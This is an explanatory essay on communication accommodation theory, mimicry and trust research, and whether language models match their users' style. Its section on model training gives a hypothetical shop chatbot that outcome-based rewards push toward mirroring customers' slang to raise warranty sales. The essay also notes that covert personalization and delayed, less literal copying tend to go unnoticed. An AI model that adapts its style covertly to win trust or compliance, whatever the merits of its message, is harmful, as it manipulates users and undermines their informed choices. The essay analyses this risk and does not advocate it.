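# Style adaptation in AI systems and the line between helpfulness and manipulation

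## What does it mean to adapt one's style to a listener?

Accommodation means adjusting how one communicates in response to the other person. People routinely use simpler grammar with children, speak more formally to superiors and slow down for foreigners. *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory* (Dragojevic, Gasiorek and Giles, 2016) describes a woman who temporarily could only whisper and found other people whispering back, although nothing was wrong with their voices. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) and *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) consider whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, do something similar with their users.

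Adapting style to a listener can make a message easier to follow. It can also make the listener like, trust or obey the speaker for reasons that have nothing to do with the message, which raises the worry about manipulation. Separating style from substance helps distinguish these two effects. Style is how a message is expressed, including its word choice, length, formality and warmth. Substance is what the message conveys, including its facts, risks and recommendations and how much confidence it expresses. A doctor who replaces "hypertension" with "high blood pressure" changes the style, while one who leaves out a drug's side effects changes the substance.

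### Four ways of responding to a listener

Most of the vocabulary comes from the social psychologist Howard Giles, who began writing about shifts of accent in the early 1970s. By then, sociolinguists could describe in detail which forms of speech went with which settings, and they explained the pattern mainly by social norms. Giles objected in *A New Approach to the Dynamics of Speech* (1979) that this explanation made the speaker look like a "sociolinguistic automaton", without moods, motives or loyalties. He proposed that people move their speech towards or away from another person's to show approval or disapproval. He and his colleagues first called this speech accommodation theory, then renamed it communication accommodation theory in 1987 as their interest spread from accents to gesture and to how people manage whole conversations.

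Convergence is accommodation that makes a speaker's style more like the listener's. The linguist Nikolas Coupland measured it in a Cardiff travel agency by comparing an assistant's pronunciation with that of 51 of her clients. He looked, for instance, at whether she pronounced the h in "house" and whether she said "walking" or "walkin'". Trudgill reports in *Dialects in Contact* (1986) that how often she used each pronunciation with a client was almost as good a guide to the client's class and education as the client's own speech.

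Convergence is rarely total. Someone who talks at 100 words a minute may speed up to only 150 when meeting a person who talks at 200. People also converge on some features and not others. When Trudgill reviewed interviews he had conducted in Norwich, he found that he had followed his informants' use of the glottal stop (the catch in the throat that can replace the t in "better") but had hardly changed his vowel in words like "path". Norwich speakers themselves vary their use of the glottal stop between formal and casual talk but keep that vowel much the same.

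Divergence makes a speaker's style less like the listener's. Richard Bourhis and Giles provoked it in a language laboratory where Welsh people who cared about their nationality were learning Welsh. A speaker with a very English-sounding voice asked them survey questions in their booths, including why they were bothering with "a dying language with a dismal future". The learners answered that question in broader Welsh accents than they had used for a neutral one, and some added Welsh words. Giles, Coupland and Coupland recount in *Communication, context, and consequence* (1991) that one woman said nothing for a while and then gently conjugated a rude verb into the microphone.

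A speaker can also keep their style unchanged, which the theory calls maintenance. Bourhis had a woman ask for directions from pedestrians in Montreal who spoke both English and French. When she asked in French, nearly half of the native English speakers replied in English.

Overaccommodation is adjustment that goes past what the listener needs or wants. The standard example is baby talk to old people. Linnda Caporael and her colleagues found that some nurses in care homes used it with groups of residents regardless of what those residents could do. Residents who could look after themselves found it demeaning, while some much frailer residents found it comforting. Because the same way of talking can suit one old person and not another, a speaker who judges by the listener's age will often get it wrong.

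Elderspeak also consists of separate adjustments, some of them useful. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) reviews the evidence on this register, which typically combines short sentences and slow speech with exaggerated intonation, words like "sweetie", and "we" where the speaker means "you". Shorter and simpler sentences can help older people follow instructions. Exaggerated intonation can reduce comprehension for some of them, and many find it patronizing. In dementia care, elderspeak roughly doubles the likelihood that a patient will resist being helped. García suggests that listeners judge the features together, so simple sentences seem like practical support when spoken in a neutral voice but imply that the listener is incompetent when spoken in a sing-song voice. He offers this partly as a hypothesis, and some older people in the studies he cites did find the intonation supportive.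 Still, it is a reason to think that speakers can sometimes remove the objectionable part of an adjustment and keep the part that helps.

### Being understood and being liked

Giles first proposed that people converge to win approval. Psychologists had found that people tend to like those who resemble them, and he treated speech as one of many ways to become more like someone else. If this is right, people who badly want approval should converge more. In 1975, Michael Natalé found that speakers with a high need for approval did move further towards their partners' loudness and length of pauses.

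People adjust their speech to be understood as well as to win approval, and both motives can be present in the same sentence. Jitendra Thakerar, Giles and Jenny Cheshire added the motive of being understood to the theory in 1982. In *Communication Accommodation Theory*, Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005) describe a cognitive function of accommodation, in which a speaker converges to help the listener understand, and an affective function, which includes converging to seem more similar and therefore more likeable.

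However, people sometimes communicate better by diverging from each other's style than by converging on it. A therapist may talk less so that the patient will talk more. A listener who cannot keep up with a fast talker may answer slowly, hoping that the other person will slow down too. A measure of how alike two people sound therefore does not show whether either has understood the other.

The speaker's two motives correspond to two ways an adjusted style can influence what the listener believes or does. On the comprehension route, the style influences the listener by helping them understand the matter better. On the liking route, it does so by making them feel closer to the speaker, whatever the merits of the message.

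A doctor can adapt to a patient who is unsure about a new tablet by dropping the jargon. If the patient then understands what the tablet does and what it risks, they may decide to take it or not, but either way the choice has improved. If the doctor instead picks up the patient's accent and turns of phrase, the patient may take the tablet because the doctor feels like one of their own. That would work about as well for a useless tablet. In practice, understanding and liking mix, since plain speech can also seem friendly and people may listen more carefully to someone they like. A doctor who only wants to be clear may still win the patient over by seeming approachable, so the speaker's motive does not determine how the influence works.

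Speakers also adapt to get something out of the listener, a motive that fits neither heading very well. *Taalgebruik op de Markt* (1980) reports that salespeople in five Taipei markets adapted their language to their customers. Observers unobtrusively recorded which languages buyers and sellers used, in a city where Mandarin had become the standard language only after 1945. In later work in Taiwan, the same researcher, van den Berg, found that salespeople converged more on customers than customers did on them, which Giles and colleagues attribute to the customers' economic power. They also cite an industrial workplace in Quebec where foremen converged more on managers than on workers. They concede that in cases like the Taiwanese one, an instrumental goal explains the convergence better than a wish for approval, which may hardly matter there.

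An instrumental motive isn't necessarily bad. A stallholder who speaks the customer's language makes the sale easier for both of them. But Dragojevic, Gasiorek and Giles acknowledge that people may also accommodate out of a desire to exploit the other person. In 1979, Giles gave the mild example of a well-known English politician who switched from his Rolls-Royce to a Mini before driving into his constituency.

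### What the listener perceives

Speakers can believe they are converging when measurements show that they are moving apart. Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire paired speakers of unequal status and found that the higher-status speakers slowed down and made their accents less standard, while the lower-status speakers sped up and made theirs more standard. Each believed that they were converging because each was aiming at a stereotype of how people of the other's status talk.

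Listeners' wishes also distort how they perceive speech. Knud Larsen, Harry Martin and Giles played 73 people a recording of a poem read by a man with a lisp. Some had been led to expect that the reader, a Dr Henderson from another university, would soon come in to discuss the poem with them. Compared with listeners who expected no meeting, they heard less of a lisp and thought his speech was more like their own. Listeners can also fail to recognize real convergence. Giles and colleagues describe West Indian immigrants in a British city who had come to sound indistinguishable from their white neighbours. The neighbours did not hear this as a move towards them, because they were trying to lose their own local working-class accent.

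When listeners notice convergence, their response depends on why they think the speaker is doing it, as an early experiment in Montreal suggested. In *Towards a theory of interpersonal accommodation through language*, Giles, Donald Taylor and Bourhis divided 80 bilingual English Canadians into four groups. Each listener had to draw a picture that a French Canadian described. The description was the same for every group, but it was given in French, a mixture of French and English, fluent English with a French accent, or halting English with mistakes. The listeners knew that the speaker had chosen the language himself. Those who heard halting English judged him more considerate than the other groups did, and more of them used French when their own turn came to describe a picture. He had communicated less smoothly than in fluent English, but they apparently appreciated the effort.

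Simard, Taylor and Giles (1976), in *Attribution Processes and Interpersonal Accommodation in a Bilingual Setting*, varied what listeners knew about a speaker's choice of language. French Canadians heard an English Canadian speak either French or English. Some listeners had no information about his command of French, some knew that he could speak it, and some learned that outside pressure had dictated his choice. Using the listeners' language was not enough to win their approval. They responded more warmly to his French when they thought he wanted to break down cultural barriers than when they attributed it to the situation. They were also less offended by his English when they believed he had been under pressure to use it.

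Giles illustrates the point with an American friend who moved to Montreal and spoke no French. While his car had American number plates, attendants at French-speaking petrol stations treated him kindly. After he had to fit Quebec plates, the attendants took him for an English Canadian and his use of English as an insult.

These experiments involved bilingual speakers in one city at a tense time, so the size of the effect may not carry over elsewhere, though the logic probably does. If the goodwill a speaker earns by converging depends partly on what the listener believes about the motive, then a speaker with a selfish motive gains by hiding it, and a listener who is wrong about the motive will give trust the speaker has not earned. Measuring how much trust and compliance people give to those who match their style requires a different kind of experiment.

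### How a language model gets its style

A language model's style comes from training, usually in several stages.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Much of that text consists of people responding to each other and adapting their style to match. Casual questions on a forum tend to get casual answers, and formal letters tend to get formal replies. A model that predicts such text well will tend to continue a conversation in the register it began in. Some convergence toward the user's style should therefore appear before anyone has rewarded the model for pleasing users.

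The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate examples of good responses to requests, written by people or by other models. This gives the model its default manner, typically the polite and orderly voice of an assistant. It can also teach accommodation directly, for example if the training set includes a response to a child's question that uses short words.

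The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The score can come from many places. For a programming task it may be whether the code passes its tests, and then the tone of the reply makes no difference. For open-ended conversation, developers have often relied on human preferences. Raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every response a number r such that the differences between the numbers predict the raters' choices:

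P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time. Training then changes the model's policy, the learned rule it uses to choose responses, to raise the average score. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from the starting model.

The raters in this arrangement may be contractors who use written guidelines to judge conversations they aren't part of. Developers can also use the reaction of the person talking to the model. A training score based on that reaction is an outcome reward, which might record a thumbs-up, a purchase or a changed belief. It records how the listener reacted but not what caused the reaction.

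An invented example shows how this affects style. A shop's chatbot recommends the same warranty to every customer, with the same facts. Customers who write in slang buy it 12 times in 100 when the chatbot uses slang back and 10 times in 100 when it does not. The reward is 1 for a sale and 0 for no sale. If the chatbot answers these customers in slang with probability p, the average reward is 0.12p + 0.10(1 − p), or 0.10 + 0.02p. This is highest at p = 1, so training will push the chatbot towards slang unless the penalty for straying holds it back. The reward is the same whether the two extra customers in every hundred understood the warranty better in their own idiom or just felt at home.

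Style adaptation is outcome-optimized when training has selected the link between kinds of listener and kinds of style because that link raised a measure of listeners' reactions. A single reply seldom reveals this. A chatbot that sells warranties might answer a slangy message in slang because its pretraining text was full of such exchanges, or because training rewarded sales and slang increased them. The difference would show if the developers changed the measure. Had they rewarded the chatbot when customers could afterwards explain what the warranty excluded, an outcome-optimized style would have shifted toward whatever helped customers do so, but there would be no reason for a style left over from pretraining to have tracked sales.

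People adapt their style to a listener mostly out of habit. According to *Characterising the Linguistic Chameleon*, mimicking a conversational partner without noticing it seems to be an intrinsic part of social interaction. Listeners' reactions also shape these habits, and a market trader who tries out different patter and keeps what sells is optimizing for an outcome in a small way. But the trader learns only from the customers at one stall, and also cares about other things, such as self-respect and what the neighbours think. Giles counted effort and loss of identity among the drawbacks that a speaker weighs against the rewards of converging on a listener's style, and he noted that someone from a private school may be unable to converge on working-class speech even if he wants to. A language model can produce hundreds of registers with about equal ease. Its training can pool the reactions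 of a very large number of people, and it takes account of a harm such as a customer's loss of self-respect only if the developers include that harm in the score.

People who talk to such a system are also in a poor position to judge its motives. The French Canadians in Montreal were making that kind of judgment when they decided how to take an English Canadian's French. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) distinguishes customization, in which users choose the features that suit them, from personalization, in which the machine adapts to users who may not know it is doing so. It cites a proposal that people with high digital literacy prefer customization and people with low digital literacy prefer personalization. If so, covert adaptation appeals most to the users least likely to detect it.

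## Does matching a listener's style win trust and compliance between people?

Testing whether matching a listener's style wins compliance requires a speaker who wants something. Psychologists have mostly measured small, countable favours, such as an offer of help, a tip or a hand with some dropped pens. Researchers on policing have instead surveyed large numbers of people about what they think of officers and whether they would obey them. The experiments tend to be small and the surveys cannot show what causes what, so a judgement has to draw on both, and on other researchers' attempts to repeat the results.

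### Speaking at the listener's own speed

Speech rate is easy to match because a speaker can make the same request faster or slower without changing a word. In *The Effects of Vocalics and Nonverbal Sensitivity on Compliance*, Buller and Aune (1988) tested whether accommodation could explain why the tone of voice that best wins help depends on how well the listener reads nonverbal cues. According to Giles and colleagues, both slow and fast talkers felt closer to a man who spoke to them at their own rate, and they were more likely to volunteer when he asked for help.

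Slow talkers also helped the man who matched their speed, which a general liking for fast speech would not explain. People tend to think well of fast speech, whatever their own speed. Street, Brady and Putman (1983) measured how fast their subjects talked and then played them a man speaking slowly, moderately or fast. Listeners found him more competent and more attractive at moderate to fairly fast rates. In a later experiment, listeners preferred speakers at their own rate to both slower and faster ones, although the ratings also depended on the sex of the people involved.

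Buller and Aune's next study, *The effects of speech rate similarity on compliance* (1992), weakened the case. They tested which of nine speech rates listeners preferred, then presented requests for help at four speeds, from unacceptably slow to unacceptably fast. Listeners again felt closer to a speaker whose rate was like their own, and they also thought better of his sociability and character. But similarity had no direct relationship with compliance. Listeners who rated the speaker higher on immediacy, the sense that someone is close and involved, complied more.

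A real effect could produce this pattern if it was too small for the experiment to detect. Suppose that matching a listener's speech rate has a correlation of 0.3 with closeness, that closeness has a correlation of 0.3 with compliance, and that matching affects compliance only through closeness. The correlation between matching and compliance is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, and a researcher would need nearly a thousand listeners for a good chance of detecting it. The results are also consistent with closeness having no effect on compliance. The experimenters controlled the speed of the request but not how close each listener felt, and people who readily help strangers may also readily find them warm.

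Neither experiment fully separates the effect of liking from that of comprehension, since people may find speech at their own pace easier to follow. Giles and colleagues cite evidence that similar speech is both more intelligible and more attractive. But a request for help is hard to misunderstand, and ratings of closeness tracked compliance, so liking seems the more likely explanation for whatever effect there was.

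### Surveys about the police

Policing researchers have used a broader idea of accommodation, which Giles and his collaborators measured by asking how politely and respectfully officers talk to people and whether officers seem to consider the other person's point of view. Hajek, Barker and colleagues (2006), in *Communicative dynamics of police-civilian encounters*, surveyed Black and White respondents in Louisiana and South Africa. In general, people who found officers accommodating trusted the police more, and people who trusted the police more said they were more willing to comply. Among White South Africans, however, how accommodating they found officers directly predicted their willingness to comply, and trust did not predict it.

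In *Expressed Trust and Compliance in Police-Civilian Encounters*, Hajek, Giles and colleagues (2008) gave a 13-item questionnaire to 682 students in Beijing, Taipei and the American Midwest. They fitted a model in which perceived accommodation raises trust and trust raises willingness to comply. Each path figure below is the predicted change in a variable, in standard deviations, when the variable before it rises by one standard deviation. The averages are on scales from 1 to 7.

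| | Beijing | Taipei | American Midwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 227 | 216 | 239 |
| Path from accommodation to trust | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Path from trust to compliance | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Average perceived accommodation | 3.95 | 3.51 | 3.89 |
| Average trust | 4.46 | 3.60 | 4.78 |
| Average stated compliance | 3.35 | 3.12 | 4.33 |

Multiplying the two paths gives a predicted effect of accommodation on compliance of about a third of a standard deviation in Beijing and the Midwest and about half in Taipei. With trust included in the model, accommodation had no separate link to compliance. These effects are substantial for social psychology, and they appeared in three quite different places.

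However, these findings do not show that polite officers cause compliance. Across the whole sample, the correlation between accommodation and trust was 0.65, and between trust and compliance 0.52. If accommodation affects compliance only by raising trust, its correlation with compliance should be the product of the two, 0.34, which is close to the actual figure of 0.31. Correlations alone cannot distinguish this explanation from another, in which students trust or distrust the police because of their families, their politics or the news, and this attitude affects both how polite they think officers are and how willing they feel to obey. That explanation also predicts 0.34, even though it assumes that officers' manners have no effect on trust or compliance.

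Using one questionnaire for everything adds to the problem, because someone in a generous mood may give higher marks throughout, which creates correlations that have nothing to do with policing. Hajek and colleagues acknowledge this problem with self-reports. Much of the variation in compliance also seems to come from something other than how accommodating officers are. On average, students in Beijing and the Midwest found officers about equally accommodating, yet the Americans scored almost a point higher on compliance. Hajek and colleagues suggest that disobeying an officer may carry a different political meaning in China, where it could amount to challenging the government.

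The survey questions are only loosely related to style matching. Students rated how pleasant, accommodating, respectful and polite officers were and how well they explained things, so an officer who spoke to everyone in the same courteous way could get the highest ratings. The surveys measured compliance by agreement with statements such as "You should obey the police", not by whether students actually pulled over or opened the boot when told to. At most, the surveys suggest that considerate communication is associated with trust.

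### Traffic stops with random assignment

Random assignment addresses the problem of prior attitudes by spreading trusting and distrustful people roughly evenly between groups. In *Testing the Effects of Procedural Justice and Overaccommodation in Traffic Stops*, Lowrey, Maguire and Bennett (2016) randomly assigned students to watch one of three video versions of a police officer stopping a driver. One version showed procedural justice, the fair and respectful use of authority. Another showed overaccommodation, and the third was a control. The researchers reasoned that accommodation might help only up to a point, after which people would begin to doubt an officer's sincerity or authority.

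Procedural justice had stronger effects than overaccommodation on viewers' trust in the officer, their sense that they should obey and their willingness to cooperate. It did not change their attitudes to the police in general, which complicates the interpretation of the surveys, because they asked about the police in general. If watching a considerate officer changes only what people think of that officer, differences in general trust probably come mostly from other sources, although many good encounters together might still raise it. The experiment also had no version in which the officer matched the driver's style moderately, so it provides better evidence on the harm of overaccommodation than on the benefit of matching style well.

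Sahin, Caplan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Procedural Justness of Encounters Through Substantiation (EPJETS)*, worked with two New Jersey police departments to test how an officer's manner affects real drivers. At each speeding stop, officers drew a card from a shuffled stack. Depending on the card, they either proceeded as usual or followed a respectful script, in which they explained the purpose of the stop with crash statistics and maps and gave the driver access to the body-camera footage. They stopped 1,423 drivers over 20 months, and 782 filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

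On five-point scales, drivers who heard the script scored 4.62 for trust and confidence in the police, compared with 4.47 for the others. For feeling obliged to obey, the scores were 4.43 and 4.31. Both differences are about a fifth of a standard deviation. At that size, a random driver who heard the script would give a higher score than a random driver who didn't about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the script had no effect. Sahin and colleagues describe the script as improving compliance, but they only measured whether drivers said in a survey that they would obey.

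The New Jersey script drew on earlier trials elsewhere. *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, by Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, compared the usual exchange at a drink-driving checkpoint in Queensland, which lasted about 20 seconds, with a conversation in which officers also explained their work in terms of road deaths. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that grades crime programmes on their evidence, rates the programme tested in a third trial, in Adana, Turkey, "Ineffective". So even when officers try to be respectful and explain themselves, the effects are small in some places and perhaps absent in others. Everyone in the New Jersey treatment group was meant to hear much the same script, so the gain came from some mixture of courtesy, reasons and openness, not from matching each driver's way of talking.

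### Repeating words and copying movements

Style matching is easier to isolate when the speaker does something simple. In *Mimicry for money* (2003), Rick van Baaren and his colleagues had a waitress repeat some customers' orders back to them word for word. Those customers left larger tips than the others. This could have meant that repetition pleased people or that its absence annoyed them, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they also measured the average tip before the waitress changed anything. Tips after repetition were larger than this baseline, which suggests that repetition itself increased them.

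Tips are better evidence of behaviour than questionnaire answers because they involve real money. But a customer who hears the order read back also knows that the waitress has got it right, so some of the extra money may have rewarded good service. A tip is also a gift for past service, so it need not involve trusting the waitress.

Copying people's movements avoids the problem that repeating an order also confirms it. *Cognitive mechanisms for responding to mimicry from others* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) describes an experiment by van Baaren and colleagues in which an experimenter and participants took turns describing advertisements. The experimenter mimicked some participants and later dropped some pens, which the mimicked participants were more likely to pick up. In follow-up work, mimicked people were also more likely to help an experimenter who had not mimicked them, and they gave more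 to charity whether or not the charity was connected to the mimic.

That generosity to outsiders complicates the idea that mimicry earns trust. If being copied makes people more helpful to everyone, the mimic benefits mainly by being the next person to ask. This would still be useful to a salesperson, but a customer who feels more helpful doesn't necessarily believe what the salesperson says.

Negotiation tests trust more directly, because each side has to decide how much to reveal and whether to believe the other. Maddux, Mullen and Galinsky had pairs of people negotiate for about half an hour and told some of them to mimic their partners. As Hale and Hamilton report, mimicry improved the results for individuals and for the pair. The partners did not like the mimics any better, but they trusted them more the longer the mimics said they had spent copying. This trust statistically accounted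 for a higher chance of a deal. However, the experimenters did not control how long each person spent copying, and someone whose negotiation is going well may find it easier to mimic or may remember having done more of it.

Mimicry may also get people to talk. Guéguen and colleagues found that people disclosed more intimate information to someone who mimicked them, and Guéguen reported separately that people gave more honest answers when mimicked. Both effects would be useful in police interviews, but these studies did not involve interrogations, where suspects have strong reasons to keep quiet and to question a friendly officer's motives.

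A person who knows she is supposed to mimic someone may also smile more or pay closer attention, so Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee had a computer do the mimicking. In *Digital chameleons* (2005), participants in virtual reality listened to an artificial character present an argument. The character copied some listeners' own head movements after a four-second delay, and for the rest it replayed another participant's head movements. The copying character was more persuasive and got better ratings, and participants could not tell that it had been copying them.

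This result is especially striking for anyone interested in machines because the program copied every movement without any information about what the listener thought or wanted. Copying a tilt of the head does not clarify an argument, so the effect, if real, is hard to explain by better comprehension. The comparison was also fair, because the other character moved its head naturally too.

### How well the results have held up

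Modern research on mimicry grew out of a 1999 experiment by Chartrand and Bargh. Students spent 15 minutes taking turns describing photographs with a woman who secretly worked for the experimenters. She mirrored the posture and gestures of some students and kept a neutral posture with others. The students she mirrored liked her more and thought the conversation had gone more smoothly.

Hale and Hamilton reviewed ten studies that measured liking and found a direct link between mimicry and liking in only five. They noted that even the positive studies reported small effects, and researchers may not have published other studies that found no effect. The evidence on trust was also mixed. Verberne and colleagues found that people trusted one virtual character more when it mimicked them, but the result did not carry over to a second character and a different test of behaviour. People tended to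 rate mimics as more persuasive, but mimicry changed their opinions less consistently.

Trzmielewska, Duras and colleagues (2024) pooled 18 comparisons in *Examining the Impact of Control Condition Design in Mimicry–Liking Link Research* and reached a much higher estimate. On average, people liked mimics 0.85 standard deviations more than non-mimics, a large effect. A test for publication bias found no strong sign of it. But the results varied far more than chance would explain, and some of the inputs look doubtful. For example, one input is a difference of 0.62 standard deviations from a study of 54 people that reported no significant effect. If the study had two equal groups, a difference that large would ordinarily be significant.

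Trzmielewska and colleagues thought that part of the disagreement came from how the non-mimics behaved. They sat nearly still in many experiments, including Chartrand and Bargh's, but moved naturally without copying in others. Most people find it odd to talk to someone who barely moves, so the experiments with still non-mimics might have been measuring how much people dislike that stillness.

In one study, psychology students interviewed 538 people for seven minutes each. Some interviewers copied the participant's movements after about two seconds, some sat still, and some made ordinary movements unrelated to the participant's. Others snapped their fingers or twirled a pen for part of the interview, and another group got no instructions about how to move. Participants then rated how much they liked the interviewer from 1 to 7.

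The median liking rating was 5.86 for interviewers who copied participants, 4.79 for those who sat still, and 5.43 for those who snapped their fingers or twirled pens. Participants liked both of the latter groups significantly less than the mimics. But interviewers who moved naturally and interviewers without instructions both got 5.71, and neither group differed significantly from the mimics. In an earlier, smaller experiment on facial expressions, published in 2023, people also liked a woman who copied their expressions more than one who kept a blank face, but not more than one whose expressions changed at random.

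The design has weaknesses. The interviewers mostly knew which behaviour they were supposed to show, and those without instructions may have mimicked people spontaneously, as most of us do. The comparison could also have missed a small advantage for mimicry. Even so, it suggests that a good part of the 0.85 comes from the awkwardness of the alternative to mimicry. People who hope to gain by mimicry usually compete with people who behave normally, and their advantage over them looks slight.

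This criticism does not apply to *Digital chameleons*, because its non-copying character also moved. Later attempts to find the effect in virtual reality have been less successful. In two experiments in London, participants sat opposite a life-sized character and took turns with it describing photographs. The character either copied the participant's head and body movements or played back movements recorded earlier from someone else. The computer controlled everything else, including the character's voice, smiles and eye contact.

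In the first London experiment, 50 people met one character that copied them after a delay of either one or three seconds, and one that did not copy them. They felt more rapport with the one that copied them, but they did not trust it more, feel more similar to it or find the interaction smoother. The evidence for the effect on rapport was weak. The data were only about three times as likely if mimicry had an effect as if it had none, and the finding would not have remained significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

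The experimenters then registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and tried again with 40 people from Europe or East Asia, each of whom met four characters. This design gave them a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they had seen before. They found no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust, although trust ratings were slightly higher with mimicry. The rapport data were nearly four times as likely if mimicry had no effect as if it had one. They also put people in a virtual maze, where they could ask the characters for advice and choose whether to follow it. Mimicry made no significant difference there either.

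These experiments covered only head and body movements, in stilted conversations with characters that lacked many ordinary expressions. They cannot rule out that mimicry works between real people, where it accompanies nods, glances and shared moods. But they are strong evidence against the idea that copying by itself reliably wins people over. The registered experiment deserves more weight than the earlier one because the researchers could not pick the most favourable of several results.

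Language style matching measures how similarly two people use function words, such as pronouns, articles and negations. Earlier research had found that couples with higher scores were more likely to stay together, and a later team proposed that matching might reflect commitment. Their first study, with 82 people, supported this. Their second, with 158, did not, and neither did three more data sets of 198, 190 and 138 people with analyses registered in advance. Couples already know each other well, so the results are weak evidence about strangers who want a favour. They do show that a plausible link between matching and closeness found in a small sample may not hold up in larger ones.

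### Unwelcome or obvious mimicry

Mimicry can also make people uncomfortable. Dalton and colleagues gave people a demanding mental task after someone had mimicked them. Those mimicked by someone of their own race did better than people who hadn't been mimicked, and those mimicked by someone of another race did worse. In a related experiment, participants assigned to be followers did worse after a leader mimicked them than participants assigned to be leaders did after a follower mimicked them. Leander and colleagues found that people judged a room to be colder after someone from another social group mimicked them than after someone from their own group did.

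Hale and Hamilton think mimicry may help only where people expect it. Friends and equals often mimic each other, while a boss or an outsider who does it seems slightly odd. This explanation is plausible and fits the older finding that overaccommodation offends people. But the evidence for it comes largely from mental tasks and temperature estimates, which are poor measures of trust.

The recipient's character also seems to matter. Stel and colleagues found that mimicry increased liking for the mimic among people who tended to choose outcomes that benefited others in a game, but not among those who played for themselves. If this finding holds up, mimicry works best on cooperative people, who may also be the easiest to take advantage of.

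Researchers know much less about what happens when people notice the mimicry, partly because they usually exclude those people from their analyses. In the first London experiment, 11 of 36 people noticed when a character copied them with a one-second delay, but only one of 26 noticed with a three-second delay. In the second experiment, eight of 48 noticed with a three-second delay. The experimenters excluded everyone who noticed from the main analysis because they might have guessed what the study was about. The published effects of mimicry therefore apply mostly to people who didn't notice it.

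*Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people notice mimicry. In the first experiment, pairs of people did a very simple version of the Turing test, in which they had to tell another human from a computer by movement alone. When the computer copied their own movements, they did worse than chance, so they tended to mistake the computer for the person. In a second experiment, people noticed the copying more often when a character mirrored their head movements than when it copied them in other ways, such as by turning them into movements around a different axis. A designer who wanted the benefits of mimicry without detection could therefore, for example, wait longer before copying or copy less literally.

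Noticing that a speaker is matching one's style may do no harm if the motive seems good, as with the bilingual speakers in Montreal, who were obviously adapting to their listeners. Participants in the mimicry experiments could not have found such a motive, because the mimicry came from an experimenter's instructions or a computer program.

### Size, reliability and route

People often respond well to speakers who resemble them, and some experiments have found that they give more help or money as a result. But on current evidence, matching probably helps only a little on average compared with being an ordinary, attentive speaker, and bodily mimicry could have almost no effect. The estimate of 0.85 standard deviations is a poor guide because it concerns liking rather than trust or compliance, and because many of the studies behind it compared mimics with people who hardly moved.

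Researchers have tested compliance much less directly than liking. Soliz and Giles reviewed 149 articles on accommodation published between 1973 and 2010, and their meta-analysis covered 76 of them, with 18,382 people. But much of this research concerns matters such as the quality of contact between groups and how close people feel. The evidence that matching changes what people do comes largely from small experiments that predate the practice of registering an analysis in advance. The results for speech rate and persuasion have already proved inconsistent, and the findings on tipping could too.

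The better-supported police trials suggest another way to win cooperation. In New Jersey, officers who gave reasons and treated drivers with respect raised trust by about a fifth of a standard deviation without adapting their speech to each driver. Explaining oneself may work at least as well as sounding like the listener, and it also teaches the listener something. No trial has compared the two directly, so this is a guess from separate studies with different outcomes.

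When matching works, the evidence suggests that it does so mainly by making people like the speaker more. Buller and Aune's listeners complied more when they felt closer to the speaker, and neither copied head movements nor a mirrored posture could have made a request easier to understand. Maddux and colleagues' findings only partly fit this explanation. Their negotiators trusted their mimics more without liking them more, and the better joint deals suggest that the two sides may have exchanged more information. Buller and Aune, van Baaren and Bailenson all varied the speaker's manner but not the merits of the request or argument, so their results cannot show whether a matched style makes people more willing to go along with bad requests as well as good ones.

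## Do chatbots match their users, and do users trust them more for it?

People who match someone's style seem to gain a little goodwill at best. A chatbot might gain more, because it can follow a user's wording more closely than a person normally would, or less, because users may not like a machine more for sounding like them. To find out, researchers need to measure how closely chatbots follow their users, and run experiments that give some users a chatbot that adapts and others one that doesn't.

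### Two ways to score a match

The language style matching score compares how often two people use a class of function words. If a is the percentage of one person's words that belong to the class and b is the percentage for the other person, the score is:

1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

For example, if articles make up 6% of a user's words and 10% of a chatbot's, the score is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. If the rates are equal, the score is 1. If only one of the two uses any articles, the score is 0. Researchers usually average the scores for several word classes.

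Swapping a and b gives the same score, so the score can't show who adapted to whom. It also needs a baseline, because English speakers use articles at broadly similar rates, so even two people who have never met can score high.

A second measure goes turn by turn and scores each speaker separately. It takes one feature, such as whether a message contains a negation, and asks how much more often than usual a reply has the feature when the message before it did:

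P(reply has feature | user's turn had it) − P(reply has feature)

If 30% of a chatbot's replies contain a negation, but 45% do when the user's message contained one, the score is 0.45 − 0.30, or 0.15. A positive score means convergence and a negative one means divergence. Researchers score the user in the same way, using the user's replies to the chatbot.

This measure has a quirk that affects how to read the results. It is equal to:

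(1 − P(user's turn had it)) × (P(reply has feature | user's turn had it) − P(reply has feature | user's turn lacked it))

In the example, if half of the user's messages contain a negation, the chatbot must use one in 15% of its replies to the rest, and 0.5 × (0.45 − 0.15) is again 0.15. The first factor depends only on how often the other speaker uses the feature, so someone whose partner almost always uses it will score close to zero, however readily they match their partner.

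### How closely models follow

Terra Blevins, Susanne Schmalwieser and Benjamin Roth used the first kind of score, among others, in *Do language models accommodate their users?* They tested sixteen models: four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Each model read at least five turns of an existing conversation and then wrote the next line for one of the speakers. The conversations came from everyday dialogues by learners of English, film scripts and radio interviews. The researchers measured how well the model's line matched the one before it, then did the same for the human's actual line and for a random line from the same collection.

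Sixteen models, each tested on three collections, gave 48 tests. In 44 of them, the model's reply matched the previous line's function words significantly better than a random line did. Models also often matched the previous line more closely than people did. They came closer to its length than the human in 30 of the 48 tests and reused more of its words in 38. They matched function words more closely than the human less often, in about 10% to 56% of tests depending on the class of word.

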